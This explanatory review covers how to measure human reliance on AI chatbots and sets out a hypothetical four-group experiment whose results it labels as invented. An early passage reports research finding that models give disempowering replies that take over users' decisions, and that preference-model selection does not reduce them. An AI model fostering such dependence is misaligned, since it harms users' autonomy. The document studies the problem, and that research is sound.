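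Badawi and colleagues state that the test, despite its name, measures patterns in responses, not atrophy in users. It could not measure atrophy because the clients had been talking to human counsellors and their next messages were already in the transcript, so a model's responses could not make them more or less dependent. With real users, the same firm advice might lead one person to come back every evening and another to solve the problem and never return. To measure dependence, researchers would have to observe the people, including when they had no access to the AI.

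Firm advice is sometimes appropriate. *Who's in Charge?* argues that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. A model that responded to someone in danger with open questions might score better on response style but help them less.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. According to *Who's in Charge?*, developers often use such documents to generate training data, but ratings from people still play a central part in training. The documents and the ratings may conflict, because a company can write a rule against encouraging reliance while the ratings reward whatever pleased users at the time. Users could still come to depend on a model that followed such a rule perfectly.

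The researchers tested one possible source of this conflict, the preference models that developers use during training to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Although this model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, selecting by its scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. This suggests that training a model to give replies people prefer will not reliably stop it from taking over their decisions. Because the prompts were artificial, the result doesn't show how often models give disempowering replies in real use.

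## A study design that would separate reliance from perceived help

Of the published experiments, Shaw and Nave's comes closest to fully separating reliance from perceived help. They gave people no chatbot, a correct one or a faulty one. But they had no sham AI, so they couldn't tell how much of people's extra confidence came from simply having a chatbot. They also didn't collect answers before the chat. One experiment with about 600 people, each taking part for about an hour, could fill both gaps. The study described here is hypothetical, and all its results are invented.

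### Four groups

Participants read the returns policies of made-up shops and answer 20 questions, such as what a customer can claim for a kettle that fails after three weeks. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right. The researchers assign each person at random to one of four groups.

| Group | What the researchers say | What a panel beside the question shows |
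|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing about AI | A progress bar |
| Sham AI | An AI adapts the page to the way you work | A progress bar and a notice that the AI is adapting the page |
| Mostly correct output | The same | The same, plus a suggested answer that is right on 16 of the 20 questions |
| Mostly faulty output | The same | The same, plus a suggested answer that is right on 4 of the 20 questions |

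Comparing the sham AI with no AI isolates the effect of expecting help, and comparing the two output groups with each other isolates the effect of the answers being right. Comparing the sham AI with the output groups is harder to interpret, since a tool that suggests answers also feels different from one that only claims to adapt a page.

Each person belongs to only one group. Von Felten and colleagues left a working AI out of their mouse experiment because every student tried every condition, and real help in one could have affected the next. Separate groups avoid this problem, but they require more people.

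The suggestions come from a script rather than a live chatbot, because Jones and colleagues found that their AI assistant struggled to defend some wrong answers coherently, which could reveal which group was getting faulty advice. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a simulated AI that would serve as a template. In every eight trials it gave five ideal suggestions, two mediocre ones and one bad one, in an order that varied between people. The researchers called it "the AI", gave it no human traits and told nobody how accurate it was. In the returns study, the wrong suggestions should also fall on different questions for different people, so that no question is always paired with bad advice.

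Both output groups see some right and some wrong suggestions, because people's performance with bad advice means little without their performance with good advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a "stress test" that measures how well people maintain their performance when an AI becomes unreliable, and points out that someone who refuses all advice would pass it. In the art judgements that Liu re-analysed, people who did better with misleading advice tended to do worse with correct advice. Liu's framework covers competence, trust, reliance and final performance, but not perceived help.

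All four groups have the same time limit per question, and the panel takes equally long to load. A hidden clock records how much of that time people use. Before the random assignment, everyone answers the same practice questions alone, and the researchers exclude people based only on those answers. Otherwise a weak reader could stay in the study by copying the AI's answers, as weak solvers could in the first fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues.

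### Ratings first, then a test without AI

After the 20 questions, everyone rates from 1 to 7 how much effort the work took and how well they did. The researchers can compare these ratings across all four groups, including the one that had no AI and so can't rate its help. The three AI groups rate the AI's help directly afterwards, because asking them earlier would prompt them to think about the AI while they judged their own work.

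Nobody learns the correct answers before giving these ratings, because feedback could affect the ratings and can change reliance. Summarising their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

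The panel then disappears for everyone, as the researchers announced at the start, and all groups answer the same 20 new questions alone. This guards against the effects of surprise and a changed screen, but people who copied suggestions will still have practiced reading policies less. The researchers therefore compare scores on the first ten questions with scores on the last ten. If the group with mostly correct output starts 6 points behind the group without AI and ends 1 point behind, its members probably just needed practice.

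### First answers from half of each group

A random half of each group chooses an answer before the panel opens and can change it afterwards. The other half sees the question for the same 20 seconds but can't answer until the panel opens. Both halves have equal time to think, so a difference between them comes from committing to an answer. A drawback is that everyone has to wait for the AI's suggestion, whereas most everyday tools show it immediately.

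This adapts the Solomon four-group design, which tests whether measuring people changes how they respond to a treatment. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) describes its use in trials of programmes that aim to change people's behaviour. Researchers randomly assign people to the programme or a control group, and assess a random part of each group beforehand. If the programme has a larger effect on those assessed, the assessment contributed to the result. In the returns study, the first answer takes the place of the assessment.

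Suppose that people who gave no first answer are 73 per cent accurate when the AI's output is mostly correct and 33 per cent accurate when it is mostly faulty. For people who gave a first answer, the figures are 67 and 37 per cent. The quality of the output then changes accuracy by 40 points in the first group and 30 in the second, so giving a first answer reduces the output's influence by a quarter. A researcher who collected first answers from everyone would report the 30-point difference without knowing that the procedure had lowered it.

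The first answers also let the researchers calculate the switch fraction, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the group without AI, the first answers show how often people correct a mistake simply by looking again.

*Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* reports a randomised trial with a common two-step analysis of this design. The researchers first tested whether the initial assessment had altered the effect of the decision aid, and they planned to combine all the groups if it had not. Because a small study can easily miss such an effect, it is safer to also report results separately for participants who had the initial assessment and those who did not.

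### Two invented results

The next table averages over the two halves of each group.

| | No AI | Sham AI | Mostly correct output | Mostly faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Self-rated performance (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Changing the quality of the output changes accuracy by 35 points but the rating by only 0.2. If everyone had copied every suggestion, accuracy would have been 80 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other, a gap of 60 points. The actual gap of 35 points is 58 per cent of that, which is a rough estimate of how far people's answers depended on the output. Researchers can calculate this without collecting first answers or using a questionnaire.

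People with mostly correct output rate themselves 1.7 points higher than people without AI. Expectation alone accounts for 0.8 points of this, because the sham AI raises ratings by that much without changing accuracy. Receiving suggestions, even mostly wrong ones, adds another 0.7, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the suggestions being right. People with faulty output do 15 points worse than people without AI but believe they did much better, so a satisfaction survey here would give almost no information about whether the tool works.

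Suppose instead that accuracy stays the same but the ratings are 3.5, 3.6, 5.2 and 2.6. Expectation adds only 0.1 points, while the quality of the output moves the rating by 2.6. People in both output groups know how well they did, so the ratings track the measured benefit. Yet reliance is as high as before. The people with faulty output may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to tell which suggestions to reject.

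In one of the experiments that Liu re-analysed, a tutorial helped people judge their own logical reasoning more accurately but hardly changed their performance with unreliable AI.

### How many people the study needs

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* gives a rough idea of the minimum sample size. This 2026 experiment on academic advising had six groups. Its researchers calculated that they needed 158 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction (one factor changing the effect of another).

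A sample of that size could miss small effects, and in the first invented result the small effect is the interesting one. To conclude that good output barely improves the rating, the researchers have to rule out a large improvement. With 150 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, about the largest in von Felten and colleagues' ratings of expected performance, the plausible range for the 0.2-point difference would run from about −0.1 to 0.5, which is narrow enough to rule out a large improvement.

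The effect of committing to an answer would be harder to estimate precisely, because it is a difference between two differences, each based on half as many people. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the plausible range would be about 30 to 40 points for the 35-point gap and about 1 to 19 points for the 10-point effect of committing. Researchers mainly interested in that effect would need a larger sample.

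### Checking the questionnaires against behaviour

Comparing the four groups shows what changes each measure, but not whether a dependence questionnaire measures dependence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a test for this kind of problem. They reasoned that every score reflects both the thing it is supposed to measure and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers measure several things by several methods and compare all the correlations.

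In one of their examples, from a study of 166 people by Mayo, peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the same two qualities correlated at only 0.10. Raters seem to have formed a general impression of each person and let it influence both ratings. The objective measure of effort correlated more strongly with rated intelligence (0.46) than with rated effort (0.40).

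How much people like AI in general could affect their answers to questionnaires on reliance, dependence and perceived help in the same way. Testing this requires a separate study, because dependence can't develop in an hour. The study might follow 300 regular users of one chatbot for a month and measure each concept twice.

| | By questionnaire | By behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | How often they say they adopt the chatbot's answers | How often they switch to its answer on test questions after giving their own |
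| AI dependence | Distress without it and failed attempts to cut down | How often they use it on days when they had agreed not to |
| Perceived help | How much time and effort they say it saves | Whether they choose it for a stranger whose score determines their bonus |

Perceived help is the hardest to measure by behaviour because it is a judgement. Willingness to pay to keep the chatbot wouldn't work as a measure, since dependent users might pay even if they don't think it helps. Having users choose whether a stranger should use the chatbot avoids this problem, because the choice doesn't affect their own access. But it shows only whether they think the chatbot improves results, not whether they think it saves effort.

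Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Two measures of the same thing should correlate substantially. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different things made by different methods, and more strongly than measures of different things made by the same method. The pattern of correlations between the things should be similar for every method. The table gives one invented set of correlations that passes and one that fails.

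| Pair | Methods | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, measured twice | Questionnaire and behaviour | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Dependence, measured twice | Questionnaire and behaviour | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Perceived help, measured twice | Questionnaire and behaviour | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reliance and perceived help | Both questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Reliance and dependence | Both questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.62 |
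| Dependence and perceived help | Both questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Reliance and perceived help | Both behaviour | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Reliance and dependence | Both behaviour | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Dependence and perceived help | Both behaviour | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Different things (six pairs) | One of each | 0.08 to 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.28 |

In the set that passes, reliance and perceived help still correlate at 0.32 to 0.35. Some correlation is expected, because people who rely on a useful chatbot should feel helped by it. The two measures of reliance need to agree better with each other than either does with perceived help, and they do.

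In the set that fails, the questionnaires correlate strongly with one another, but each correlates weakly with the behavioural measure of the same thing. Someone using only the questionnaires would conclude that reliance and feeling helped nearly always go together, although the behavioural measures correlate at 0.18.

Most of the real data Campbell and Fiske examined did badly on their test, and they warned that a single correlation between two measures of the same thing can mislead without the other correlations in the table. The correlation of 0.355 between programming students' self-assessed and measured over-reliance is of this kind. Tsuchiya and Baba collected more of the data the test needs. They measured reliance by behaviour and with six questionnaire items, and perceived usefulness with four more, but did not measure dependence. Padmakumar and colleagues cite Campbell and Fiske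 for a different check. They deleted some AI-assisted steps from their recordings and confirmed that the offloading score fell, by 12.9 per cent at the highest level of deletion. The drop shows that the score responds to AI use, but not that it measures something different from perceived help.

Random error can make a good questionnaire fail. Suppose its true correlation with behaviour is 0.6. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, but the behavioural measure rests on a few test questions and has a reliability of only 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.34. Two questionnaires on different things, each with a reliability of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 between them, will show 0.40, so the questionnaire will wrongly fail. To address this, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, use several indicators for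 each measure, estimate the correlations without random error, and test the differences between them statistically. For behaviour, this requires enough test questions to split into several sets.

### Why controlling for perceived help can mislead

Controlling statistically for perceived help, or comparing only people who gave similar ratings, does not isolate the effect of reliance. The AI changes the ratings, so people in different groups who gave the same rating are not alike.

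Suppose half of each group are strong readers, who get 70 per cent right, and half are weak readers, who get 30 per cent right. The sham AI changes nobody's accuracy, but it makes more people think they did well.

| | No AI | Sham AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their performance high | 60 strong, 15 weak | 75 strong, 45 weak |
| Accuracy of those people | 62% | 55% |
| Rated their performance low | 15 strong, 60 weak | 30 weak |
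| Accuracy of those people | 38% | 30% |
| Accuracy of everyone | 50% | 50% |

The sham AI had no effect on accuracy, but it seems to lower accuracy by 7 points among people with high ratings and by 8 among those with low ratings. Comparing people with similar ratings undid the random assignment, because the sham AI had moved weak readers into the high-rating group and strong readers out of the low-rating one.

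*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that this bias can go in either direction and be of any size. It reports that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals conditioned on such variables. Excluding people for failing a check after the treatment has begun causes the same problem, so the researchers in the returns study shouldn't drop participants who doubted the sham AI.

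The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes another mistake. If feeling helped leads people to follow more suggestions, part of the AI's effect on reliance passes through that feeling, and controlling for it removes that part from the estimate. If reliance also makes people feel helped, each causes the other, and adjusting for one can't give an unbiased estimate of its effect on the other.

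The safe analysis is to compare the groups separately on reliance and perceived help. To find out whether feeling helped increases reliance, researchers would have to randomly vary that feeling while keeping the suggestions the same, perhaps by praising the tool to only some people.

Adjusting for how much participants like AI is safer if researchers measure it before the experiment, although the questions may then prime participants to think about AI. In *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse a compromise in which a random half of participants answer such questions before the treatment and the rest answer afterwards. They show that, without further assumptions, even this design can't establish whether, say, enthusiasts respond more strongly than sceptics. A separate survey some weeks before the experiment is probably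 the best option. Blackwell and colleagues cite experiments in which the timing of the questions made little difference, but also evidence that some priming effects last for weeks.

### Deception and duration

The sham AI is a deception, and the faulty group receives bad advice from a tool the researchers present as help. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. A similar warning would make the returns study easier to justify, though it might make people suspicious of every suggestion and lower reliance. Afterwards, the researchers should explain which groups existed and give each person the correct answers to the questions they saw. The shops are made up, so anyone who forgets the explanation won't misjudge a real refund as a result.

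One session also can't show AI dependence, because a worse score in the test without AI might be temporary. Repeating the study over several months would help, but few people would keep believing in a sham AI that never did anything, and giving people faulty advice in their real work for that long would be hard to defend. A long study would probably have to compare a working AI with no AI, so it couldn't separate the effect of the output from the effect of expecting help.
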